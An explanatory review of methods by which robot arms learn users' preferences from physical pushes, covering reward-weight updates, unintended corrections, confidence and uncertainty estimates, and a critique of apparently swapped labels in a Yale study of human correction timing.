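Sinico, Boschetti and Neto (2025), in *Enhancing Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, fixed a plain square of plexiglass to the end of a commercial KUKA arm, and people drew digits on it with a finger. The plexiglass had no sensors, but the arm's joint torque sensors picked up forces of only 1 to 2 N, and a neural network identified the digit. In a demonstration, each digit stood for a fruit, so drawing a 1 made the robot fetch an apple.

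Training on several people made a network much better at recognising a newcomer's digits. A network trained on 1,500 digits from one person recognised 99% of that person's digits but only 46% of a newcomer's. With the same number of digits from three people, accuracy for a newcomer rose to 92%, and to 94% when the robot's pose varied. Classifiers trained on one user's corrections and bumps might also improve with data from more people, although people who push similarly may still bump into things differently.

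Some signals are easier to remember because they resemble what people already do. With *SixthSense* (2026), a person can pull a humanoid's arm to tell it to stand up. Fu and colleagues divided a four-legged Spot robot's body into regions that each trigger an action when touched, and modelled the movement commands on the cues riders and trainers use with horses.

A large touch region on the robot's casing is easier to use than a drawn digit, but it is also easier to trigger by mistake. An elbow can easily land on a patch that means "turn left" but will rarely trace a 7. More unusual signals are less likely to happen by accident but take longer to make.

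That becomes a serious drawback in an emergency. Each digit takes about two seconds to draw, and in that time an arm moving at 25 cm per second would cover half a metre. The robot then says which command it has recognised and waits for a confirming touch, which is sensible because it misreads about one in 17 digits drawn by newcomers. A frightened person may also forget the code, and a visitor won't have learned it.

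Sinico and colleagues therefore use the digits only while the robot is waiting for an instruction. Once it is moving, it stops at any touch it detects on the arm. Two quick taps make it continue, and if they don't come in time, it goes back to waiting. An accidental brush therefore only pauses the robot, which usually does little harm. But a person who wanted the coffee carried lower would have to stop the arm, draw a digit and confirm it before the cup moved down. Stopping also doesn't free a hand that the arm has trapped against the table.

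## How can a robot infer a preference from a push?

It would be easier to push the cup down once, and have the robot carry it low from then on, than to stop the arm and draw a digit every time it carries the coffee too high. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this, which Losey and colleagues later extended. The method treats a push as evidence about a reward function that the person knows and the robot has to estimate. After a push, the robot revises its estimate and replans the rest of the task.

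### Scoring the task

The reward at any moment is a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for human effort:

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features such as the cup's height and tilt, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is the list of weights that set how much each feature matters. The person's push is u, and λ sets how heavily effort counts. Because of the effort term, a robot that relied on someone to hold the cup down would score badly even if the cup stayed at the right height.

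The robot can calculate the features but doesn't know θ. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The push is unusual evidence because it also moves the arm.

A weight on height can represent only a preference for lower or higher, not for a specific height such as 15 cm above the table. The robot settles on a particular height only when another feature, such as path length, offsets that preference.

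### When a push counts as evidence

To learn from a push, the robot needs an observation model, which says how likely each push would be for each set of weights the person might have. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people choose helpful pushes most often, but not always:

P(u | θ) ∝ exp(Q)

Q is the total reward that would follow from the push if the robot then chose the best actions according to θ. Because of the exponential, a push that leads to two more units of reward than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

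Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that the person wants the cup low and a 90% probability that they don't care. The person then pushes down. In the robot's model, someone who wants the cup low is seven times as likely to make that push as someone who doesn't care. The probability that the person wants the cup low therefore rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 44%.

If the observation model were uniform, every push would be equally likely whatever the person wanted. The push would multiply both probabilities by the same number, so the robot's estimate would stay at 10%. Losey and colleagues point out that this treats pushes as random disturbances. An impedance-controlled arm behaves as if it used this model.

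### Making the calculation fast enough

An exact solution would take far too long for an arm that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so Losey and colleagues simplify the problem in several ways.

The robot plans as though it will learn the person's true weights a moment later. This lets it separate planning from learning, but unlike the followers in Mojtahedi's study, it never experiments to find out what the person wants.

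The robot also stores only its single best estimate of the weights, rather than a probability for each possible set of weights. It therefore can't consider two explanations for a push at once, such as that the person wants the cup low everywhere or only wants it to clear the lamp.

The robot compares whole paths instead of working out the best response to every situation. It treats the push as a sign of the path the person would have preferred.

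Losey and colleagues tested the last two simplifications in a flat simulated world with only two candidate weights, where a fuller calculation was feasible. They measured regret, the reward lost by not behaving ideally. When the simulated person followed the observation model, the simplified robot had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the robot that tracked probabilities. The researchers considered this difference negligible compared with the difference between either robot and one that didn't learn. A person correcting a real arm could have many more possible preferences, so the simplifications could increase regret more.

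### From a force to an intended path

A push lasts a moment, but a path covers the whole task. To get from one to the other, the robot spreads the force along its planned path:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U contains the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so A's inverse spreads the change to neighbouring points. The start and end stay fixed. The constant μ sets how far a given force bends the path.

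The shape of the bend depends on A. Bajcsy and colleagues used a version based on acceleration, and the later paper used one based on velocity. With the velocity version, a downward push halfway along a level path makes a V-shaped dip that is deepest at the push and shrinks steadily towards both ends. The same push makes a shallower dip near the ends. A tenth of the way along, the dip is only about a third as deep, so the robot learns less from the push.

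Because the robot doesn't know the stiffness of the person's arm, the designer has to choose a value for μ.

### Updating the weights

The robot then compares the features of the two paths:

new weights = old weights + a (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

Suppose the height feature is the cup's average height over the trip, on a scale from 0 at the tabletop to 1 at the highest the arm can carry it. The planned path scores 0.8. The push creates a dip 0.6 deep at the middle, which lowers the average to 0.5. With a step size, a, of 0.5, the weight on height changes by

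0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.15

The robot gives height a lower weight and replans, so it carries the cup lower for the rest of the task. It uses the V-shaped path only to estimate the person's preference and does not follow it. The new plan helps if the person wants the cup low throughout, but if they only wanted it to clear the lamp, the V-shaped path was closer to what they wanted.

The rule follows from the observation model once the robot compares the intended path only with the planned one, and not with every path the person might have wanted. It then looks for the weights that maximise

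θ · (features of the intended path − features of the planned path) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2a

The first part favours weights that make the intended path look much better than the planned one. The second part keeps the weights close to the robot's initial estimate, θ₀. Without it, the robot could always improve the fit by making the weights larger. The step size controls how far the weights can move from θ₀. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on θ.

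How much lower the robot carries the cup depends on its other weights. Suppose the robot also loses reward equal to the square of the cup's distance from its original height of 0.8, and its weight on height starts at zero. After the update, the best height is 0.725, a quarter of the way to 0.5. But the robot repeats the update at every time step while the person is pushing. If the person keeps aiming for 0.5, the next update brings the cup to about 0.67. The updates end when the person lets go, so the person can make up for a badly chosen μ or step size by pushing for more or less time, provided they can tell what the robot is planning.

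Losey and colleagues try to make the robot's plan easier to feel. Their robot replans the whole path from start to goal, rather than from wherever the person has pushed the arm. The arm therefore keeps pulling towards the new path, and the person can feel whether that path needs another correction.

A robot that learns from pushes can also need fewer of them than one that only bends its path, as the planner for taking computers apart does. In one simulation, the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more.

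### The first test with people

Bajcsy and colleagues compared the learning robot with the same arm under ordinary impedance control. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm in three tasks: one where it tilted a cup, one where it carried the cup too high above the table, and one where it moved the cup over a laptop. Each person attempted each task twice with each version.

With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's behaviour came closer to the target. They also rated most aspects of the learning robot much higher on a seven-point scale:

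| Average rating (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| It was easy to anticipate how the robot would respond | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The small difference in the last row was not significant, nor was the difference on a second question about predictability. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". This may happen because a small change in the weights can make a very different path score best, such as one around the laptop instead of over it. Unpredictable responses are a drawback because the system relies on people to judge when they have pushed enough.

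The force and time results are probably less certain than the study's statistics suggest. The ten people completed 120 trials between them, and the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated these trials as independent. The ratings analysis counted each person once and still found large differences.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the participants' preferences for them. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original path and a target path, and asked them to achieve the target path with as little intervention as possible. The experiment therefore tested whether people could convey a preference they had been given, but not whether the robot could discover the participants' own preferences.

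The robot's inference was also easy because each task had only one relevant feature besides path length, and the robot already knew what that feature was. It didn't have to decide which part of a push the person intended.

The experiment was also designed so that every push was a correction, so the impedance-controlled robot was always wrong to return to its old path. The results show that learning helps when there is something to learn from each push, but they don't show how often that is true in a kitchen.

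### What has to be true

The robot makes several assumptions on the way from a force to a preference, and each could fail separately:

| Assumption | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The person pushed because the robot was doing the task wrongly | Recordings of everyday contact, with people explaining soon afterwards why they touched the arm |
| The formula for spreading the force gives the path the person wanted | People guide the arm along their preferred path just after pushing it, and researchers compare the two paths |
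| People are exponentially more likely to make more helpful pushes | The model predicts new pushes better than rival models do |
| The preference is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows | Learners without this restriction do no better, even on unfamiliar tasks |
| Each push is separate evidence | A learner that considers all the pushes together does no better |
| The preference lasts for the rest of the task | Researchers move the lamp and see whether people push the cup back up |

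*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tried to predict whether and when people would intervene, using data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion did better than one that used only the exponential measure of the motion's quality. That measure considered only path length, so the result shows that people care about more than efficiency. A richer reward function within the same exponential model might have predicted interventions better.

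The weighted sum has also done poorly on the same group's data. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang used 876 of the corrections to infer where people wanted the shape to go. The best weighted sum had an average error of 1.57, where zero is a perfect match with the true distribution of goals. A small neural network given the same features and comparisons had an error of 0.07. The features described how the arm moved relative to each possible goal, so the result doesn't show that preferences about height or tilt are equally hard to express as a weighted sum. The researchers set the goals, as Bajcsy and colleagues had done.

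Pushes are probably not independent pieces of evidence. If the robot updates ten times a second, it treats a one-second push as ten independent pieces of evidence, although the person made only one decision. Separate pushes can also belong to a single plan. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. A person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the water brings it closer to the second and squeezes the bag, so a robot that considers this push alone infers that the person wants the bag squeezed.

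Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of corrections together. They add up the rewards of the paths after each correction, giving earlier ones less weight, and subtract the person's total effort. For each preference the person might have, they then compare this score with the best one possible with the same number of corrections. The robot calculates those best scores in advance, so it can still learn during the task. In online and in-person experiments, people conveyed their objectives better this way than when the robot treated corrections separately or considered only the final path.

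### Adding demonstrations and rankings

A push is one of several ways to show a robot what to do. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines corrections with demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, and with the person's rankings of paths they have watched.

Their method turns all three into comparisons. A neural network gives each path a score, R, and the probability that the person prefers path 1 to path 2 is

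exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If path 1 scores one point higher, the probability that the person chooses it is 73%. Training adjusts the network so that it gives high probabilities to the choices the person made. A ranking provides these choices directly. For a demonstration, the software creates slightly altered copies of the path and assumes that the person prefers the original. For a correction, it assumes that the person prefers the corrected segment both to what the robot had planned and to altered copies of the correction.

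Comparing a correction with altered copies of itself can teach the network a wrong preference. Someone who wants the cup at 15 cm might push it down from 30 cm to 25 cm and let go because the arm is stiff. They prefer 25 cm to 30 cm, but if one of the altered copies is at 23 cm, the network also learns, wrongly, that 25 cm is better than 23 cm. Wang's method avoids this by assuming only that the corrected motion is better than the motion it replaced.

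The robot can also ask the person to rank paths. It trains three networks on the same feedback and shows the person pairs of paths that the networks score differently, because the answers about those pairs are the most informative. This partly restores the robot's ability to seek out information, which the earlier method gave up for speed.

In simulations with six pieces of feedback in total, a mixture of all three kinds produced lower regret than any one or two kinds. The method did about as well as a competing method that was given the relevant features. Mehta and Losey then asked 15 people to teach a real arm, five on each of three tasks. Their method had lower regret than all three competing methods when people taught the arm to keep its distance from them. It beat two of the three at carrying a cup low and at scooping and pouring. The competing methods used different learning algorithms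 as well as different feedback, so the simulations are better evidence that mixing feedback helps.

A second set of simulations tested what happens when the robot's list of features is incomplete. When the list was complete, methods built around a weighted sum learned at least as well as the neural network, because they had less to work out. When the list contained only the distance to the goal, a weighted-sum robot took every correction to be about that distance. The neural network then did better at keeping a cup upright and avoiding a laptop, but at staying close to the table it didn't significantly outperform one of the two methods it was compared with.

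### Adding words or moving the lamp

People often explain a correction while they make it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the push-based update with what the person says. One language model picks out the features the person is talking about, and another estimates how much the weights of those features should change and how confident the robot should be in that estimate. The weights of features the person doesn't mention barely change, even if the push altered those features.

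In the cup example, the push suggests lowering the weight on height by 0.15. Suppose the person also says "much lower, please", which the language model converts to a change of −0.4. If the robot treats the push and the words as equally reliable, it lowers the weight by 0.275, halfway between the two. If the person says "mind the lamp" instead, the robot can leave the weight on height almost unchanged and adjust the weight on distance from the lamp, if it has that feature.

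In simulations of driving and of a robot arm, *QuickLAP* combined physical corrections with language and reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining the two in simpler ways. People also preferred the behaviour it learned, but they were correcting a simulated car with a gaming steering wheel, and talking while pushing on a moving robot arm may be harder.

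Words can also supply a feature that the robot lacks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) specifies the features from spoken or written corrections and sets their weights from demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person to demonstrate what they want.

Another approach uses human corrections only to narrow down which adjustments the robot should try. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the robot then chooses among them by how well they perform the task, so it doesn't copy a clumsy correction. But it needs a way to measure success without the person. That is possible when the task is to put a peg in a hole, but not when success depends on whether someone likes their coffee carried at 15 cm.

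Sometimes the clearest correction doesn't involve touching the robot. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), people move objects while the robot's motion stays the same. If someone slides a lamp aside without changing the path of a cup the robot is carrying, the problem must have been the lamp, not the cup's height.

Ngui and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. None of their models could identify which object mattered from the robot's movements alone. When the laptop moved instead, one model learned to avoid it and ignore the cup. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, and they plan a user study to find out when people would naturally move the robot and when they would move the things around it.

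## Which part of a deliberate push did the person mean?

Someone who pushes the gripper down to lower the cup will often also tilt it slightly. The arm has several joints, so a push on the gripper can rarely move the cup in one way without also moving it in another. The tilt is an unintended correction, a change that a deliberate push makes to a feature the person did not mean to alter. Unlike an accidental bump from an elbow, the push is a real correction, and only part of its effect is accidental.

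The learning rule described earlier treats the tilt and the drop in height alike. In the cup example, the push lowers the height feature from 0.8 to 0.5, which takes 0.15 off the weight on height. Suppose it also raises the tilt feature from 0.1 to 0.3. With the same step size of 0.5, the weight on tilt changes by

0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.10

If that weight started at zero, the robot now earns reward for tipping the cup, and its new plan may spill the coffee. If it started at −0.5, the robot is still penalized for tipping the cup, but by a fifth less. The person can twist the cup upright again, but the twist may change its height.

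### Learning about one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. Ideally, the robot would calculate how changing each weight alone would alter its best path, then pick the feature whose predicted change best matches the push. That takes too long on a real arm, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature, and the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

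Height changed more than tilt (0.3 versus 0.2), so the robot lowers the weight on height by 0.15 and keeps the weight on tilt the same. It chooses which weight to change at every time step, so the person can lower the cup first and straighten it afterwards.

The choice depends on how the designer scales the features. Suppose a tilt of 1 means the cup is lying on its side, so the push tilted it by 18 degrees. If the designer had used 1 to mean 45 degrees, the same push would have changed tilt by 0.4, more than it changed height. The robot would then have added 0.2 to the weight on tilt and learned nothing about height.

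Losey and colleagues first tested the one-feature rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. Under the full update, the robot wrongly learned that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo this. The simulated person corrected the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps under the full update and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules performed identically. The researchers built the sideways pull into the simulation, so the results show that the one-feature rule can fix this kind of error but not how often people make it.

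Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers explained how the two rules worked but did not tell people how to push.

| One-feature rule compared with the full update | Only height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
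| Height of the cup on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Angle of the cup on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

Participants also felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with the one-feature rule. However, the rule didn't significantly reduce how long or how hard they pushed, and they didn't feel significantly more successful.

Surprisingly, a rule for isolating one feature did worse on height when height was the only thing to correct. The selection step may explain this. Whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot would have updated only the weight on tilt and learned nothing about height, whereas with the full update it would have learned something about height each time. Losey and colleagues don't settle the cause. They suggest that the rule is more useful when people have several things to correct,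 but two tasks are not much evidence for that.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

The one-feature rule always picks a feature from the robot's list, so it picks wrongly whenever the list leaves out what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for its angle. When a person twists the cup upright, the twist also moves it slightly up or down, so the robot changes how high it carries the cup. With the ordinary update, the arm's path began to oscillate.

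Their method estimates how well any preference the robot can represent would explain the push. It adds a number, β, to the observation model:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(βQ)

When β is zero, the model treats every push as equally likely, so the robot learns nothing from the one it receives. The model predicts that the person will almost always make the most helpful push when β is high. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it for each push and call it situational confidence.

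Estimating β and the weights together would take too long during a push, so the robot uses a shortcut based on wasted effort. It calculates how the push changed the features it knows about, then finds the gentlest push, u∗, that would have changed them by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u∗‖²)]

Here k is the number of independent components in the push, and λ is the effort penalty from the reward function. A large gap between the two pushes suggests the person was trying to correct something the robot has no feature for.

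Suppose the robot knows only about height, and a person pushes with 10 N. If 9.5 N of that points down and 3.1 N points sideways, the gentlest push with the same effect on height is 9.5 N, and the gap is about 10. If the two numbers swap, the gap is about 90, and the robot's confidence is about nine times lower. (The actual system uses joint torques.)

The robot then turns its confidence into a fraction, w, between 0 and 1, and scales the ordinary update by it:

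new weights = old weights + w a (features of the intended path − features of the planned path)

The researchers calibrated this step using recorded pushes from people they had told what to correct. When w is 0.2, the push that would have lowered the weight on height by 0.15 lowers it by only 0.03.

The robot calculates confidence separately for each feature, because people tend to accidentally change more than one. This could also help with the tilted cup. A 10 N downward push is an inefficient way to tilt the cup if a light twist would have tilted it just as far, so the robot should learn little about tilt from that push.

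Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot lacked the relevant feature in half of the tasks. In those, its behaviour came significantly closer to the target with the confidence estimate than with the ordinary update, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, although 12 participants could be too few to reveal a small loss.

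Participants did not rate the robot significantly higher for understanding what they wanted or completing the task. That makes sense, because learning less keeps the robot from adopting a wrong preference but doesn't teach it the right one. If the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the person still has to keep straightening the cup.

The robot can also be confident and wrong. In a test that used full demonstrations, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

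In another test, the robot had the right feature but defined it differently than people did. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path was to drop the cup almost to the table at once and carry it just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like mistakes. The robot could identify the preference clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

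Adding features makes some of these errors less likely, but it also makes it easier to find some combination of features that explains any single push. The robot therefore needs more varied evidence to detect that a feature is missing. Low confidence can mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person doesn't push in the way the observation model predicts.

### Remembering what is still uncertain

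A robot can also learn from an ambiguous push while tracking which conclusions are doubtful. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a person who pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from a nearby table. The ordinary update teaches the robot to avoid both, though the person may not mind the coffee crossing the table. The robot in the paper stores its uncertainty about the weight it gives each object, so that uncertainty can be low for the laptop and high for the table.

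The method uses a Kalman filter, a standard technique for combining noisy measurements. It replaces the fixed step size with a gain that depends on how uncertain the robot is. In a simplified version with one feature, the gain is

P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the robot's estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, and N is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections. If N is 1, a weight with a variance of 1 has a gain of 0.5, while a weight with a variance of 0.01 has a gain of about 0.01. A push that changes both features equally therefore moves the uncertain weight about 50 times as far.

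If earlier corrections have made the robot confident that the cup should stay level, one accidental tilt will barely change that belief. But the robot will also respond slowly if the person changes their mind, unless the designer lets its uncertainty grow between corrections.

The robot can also use its uncertainty to get more informative corrections. If it already knows to avoid the laptop, it can start nearer the table, where the person's next push is more likely to reveal whether the table matters. Losey and O'Malley simulated 48 arrangements of the laptop, table and starting position. The filter learned faster than the ordinary update, even though the simulated person violated the filter's assumptions by correcting only the worst point on each path. They did not test it with real people.

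The filter's formula for updating uncertainty doesn't include the correction, so repeated pushes can make the robot more certain even when they concern something it has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues point out that tracking uncertainty over a set of hypotheses helps a robot choose among them but doesn't help it tell whether any of them is right.

### Reading several pushes together

A person who tilts the cup while lowering it may straighten it with the next push. Taken separately, the two pushes suggest contradictory goals, a tipped cup and a level one. Li and colleagues' method for two arms carrying a grocery bag avoids this contradiction by scoring all the corrections as parts of one plan.

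In their in-person experiment, nine people each corrected the arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify which of three objectives the person had. It was right in 37 of the 45 trials when it used the whole sequence of corrections, 24 when it used only the final path, and 14 when it treated each push separately. Guessing would have been right about 15 times. When the robot treated pushes separately, it sometimes favoured the correct objective at first, then abandoned it as more corrections arrived.

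The final path was a poor guide because people could move only one arm at a time. One part of the path might have the bag in the right place and another the right shape, but no path got both right throughout. In an online version with 15 people, the final path worked about as well as the sequence of corrections when there was only one robot to correct. Sequences seem to matter most when people can't fix everything at once.

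The method needs a short list of candidates because the robot calculates the best corrections for each one in advance. It also assumes that all the pushes reflect a single preference. If one person pushes the cup down and another then pushes it up, the robot will look for one objective that explains both pushes.

### Training the update on imperfect pushes

With the confidence method, the robot learns less from a clumsy push. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) instead try to make the robot learn the right thing from it. In their example, someone wants a cup kept away from a pitcher but pushes too hard. The robot overreacts, the person pushes back, and the arm alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

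An update helps if it brings the robot's weights closer to the person's true weights, θ∗:

‖θ∗ − new weights‖ < ‖θ∗ − old weights‖

With a single weight, an update improves the robot's estimate only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. If the true weight on height is −0.4 and the robot starts at zero, any change between 0 and −0.8 is an improvement. A change beyond −0.8 overshoots and leaves the estimate further from the true weight than it was at the start.

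Before the robot is used with a real person, the software simulates people with different preferences and adds random errors to their pushes. It then trains a neural network to adjust the ordinary update so that as many pushes as possible satisfy the condition. The designer supplies a prior describing the preferences people are likely to have. If people usually either want the cup kept well away from the pitcher or don't care, the robot can interpret a wide range of awkward pushes as one preference or the other.

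The condition applies to all the weights together, so it doesn't rule out every unintended correction. Suppose the true weights are −0.4 for height and 0 for tilt, and the robot starts with both at zero. The full update from the cup example reduces the overall error from 0.40 to 0.27, so it meets the condition even though the robot has learned to tip the cup. Training favours updates that reduce the error further, which pushes the network somewhat towards removing the tilt from the update.

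Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the one-feature rule and the confidence method in a study with 12 people and three tasks. With StROL, people spent significantly less time correcting the robot, and the robot learned their objective more accurately. With the other two methods, some people corrected the robot for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few attempts. Mehta and colleagues attribute such problems to the fact that the one-feature rule learns slowly and the confidence method tends to ignore people whose corrections are very noisy.

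StROL had an advantage, however, because its prior included the correct behaviour for two of the three tasks. In simulations with an incorrect prior, it did no better than the same two methods.

A strong prior can also make an unusual preference hard to teach. Someone might want the cup held beside the pitcher for a refill, but the robot could treat their pushes as failed attempts to keep the two apart. To reduce this risk, Mehta and colleagues cap the network's adjustment at the size of the original update.

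### Moving objects instead of the robot

All of these methods infer what the person meant from how the push displaced the robot. Ngui and colleagues argue that displacement can't convey some preferences clearly. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop, for example, also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. With their method, people move the objects instead of correcting the robot's motion, so they can't accidentally tilt the cup.

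When a laptop and a second cup stand side by side, a push away from one is also a push away from the other, so even a better method of choosing features can't reveal from that push alone which object mattered. The robot needs other evidence, such as a spoken explanation, a push when the objects are farther apart, or a person moving only the laptop.

How well an edit generalises depends on the model that learns from it. The most consistent model in the simulations relied on hand-specified information about each object, including its type and its position relative to the gripper. Two more flexible models learned to avoid a much wider area around the laptop than necessary. But they did well when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, and they made almost no error when the cup was closed.

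A person can't use the placement of objects to express a preference about the robot's motion itself, such as its speed or the angle of the cup. Like accidental contact, moving an object also may not be meant as a correction. People move lamps to read by them, and a robot that treated every rearrangement as a correction would learn from changes that had nothing to do with it.

### The errors each method prevents and risks

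| Method | Error it helps prevent | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | Missing something the person meant to change | Learning from side effects, such as the tilt |
| One feature at a time | Learning from smaller side effects | Picking the wrong feature, or ignoring a second one that the person also meant |
| Confidence in each push | Forcing a push to fit features that don't explain it | Ignoring a clumsy but meaningful push, or trusting a feature that changed by coincidence |
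| Uncertainty about each weight | Treating a guess as settled | Becoming certain when the right feature is missing |
| Whole sequence of pushes | Mistaking a temporary side effect for a preference | Combining unrelated pushes into one plan |
| StROL | Overreacting to imperfect pushes | Mistaking an unusual preference for a common one |
| Moving objects | Confusing an object with its neighbours | Learning from objects people moved for other reasons |

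The experiments don't establish an overall ranking because most used different tasks and compared different methods. Some of the methods could work together. For example, a robot could track its uncertainty about each weight and also check whether any of its features explain the push.

Learning too little often seems safer than learning the wrong thing. If the robot ignores a push, the cup returns to its old height and the person can see that they need to push again, whereas if it learns to tip the cup, nobody may notice until it carries a fuller one. But ignoring pushes can also lead people to give up, as some did in the StROL study, and a robot that learns only from pushes can't distinguish them from people who are satisfied.

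## Do people push exactly when the robot is wrong?

Someone who doesn't touch the robot while it carries the cup may be happy with the cup's height. They may also be waiting to see whether the robot lowers it, have given up on correcting the robot, or be looking away. Learning methods rarely distinguish these cases.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) relies on interventions alone. The robot loses a point for the step just before a person takes over, scores zero for every other step, and learns to avoid losing points. Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to step in when the robot does something bad, but not that they correct it well, since it is often easier to notice a mistake than to fix it.

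Methods that learn preferences from pushes rely on part of this assumption, because they take a push to mean that the planned path was wrong. When nobody pushes, they learn nothing and the robot keeps its current plan, so in practice it acts as if the person approved.

### Sixty people and a scripted robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Yale University tested these assumptions with a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Sixty people each supervised 64 placements and could take hold of the gripper whenever they chose. The researchers programmed the arm to succeed without help in 25% of placements for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of the programmed failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes but ended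 near the right one.

The arm's movements were either efficient, exaggerated to reveal the goal early ("legible"), or misleading. The type of movement made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether to step in.

Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

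The researchers expected people to trust the good robot, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They expected people to distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly. The published results reversed all three predictions:

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining when people stepped in, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
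| Path remaining when people stepped in, efficient motion | 5% | 14% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) had earlier found that the scores people gave to a software agent depended on its current behaviour, which supports the general idea that people judge a learner partly by its recent performance.

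### The published rates don't fit together

The Yale paper also reports that 4.1% of uncorrected placements were headed for failure with the poor robot, and 7.1% with the good one. It therefore advises researchers to be more cautious about treating a lack of correction as approval when the robot is highly competent. But these figures don't follow from the paper's other rates.

Of 1,000 placements by the poor robot, 750 would fail and 250 would succeed. If people miss 11.3% of the failures, 85 go uncorrected, along with 245 of the successes. So 85 of the 330 uncorrected placements, or 26%, would have failed. The same calculation for the good robot gives 7 out of 683, or 1%. Averaging over people instead of placements could shift these results somewhat, but could not bring 26% down to 4.1%.

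The paper probably swapped two labels, "missed correction rate" (the share of failures that people didn't correct) and "false omission rate" (the share of uncorrected placements headed for failure). Its appendix counts 1,411 corrections of the poor robot and 539 of the good one. With the current labels, the published rates imply about 1,287 and 608. Swapping the labels makes the numbers fit much better.

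If the two labels were swapped, people missed 4.1% of the poor robot's 1,440 failures, which is 59, and corrected the other 1,381. The remaining 30 corrections must have been needless. That leaves 509 uncorrected placements, of which 59, or 11.6%, were going to fail. The paper reports almost the same figure, 11.3%, under the other label. For the good robot, the same calculation gives 2.5%, and the paper reports 2.8%. The swap also fits the appendix's separate rates for the second half of the experiment.

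The paper probably also swapped the labels on its two measures of needless corrections. If the printed labels were right, under 1% of corrections to the poor robot would have been needless, compared with 23% for the good one, but the paper reports no significant difference on this measure.

| | Poor robot, labels as printed | Good robot, labels as printed | Poor robot, labels swapped | Good robot, labels swapped |
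|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% | about 6% | about 6% |
| Uncorrected placements headed for failure | about 26% | about 1% | about 12% | about 2.5% |

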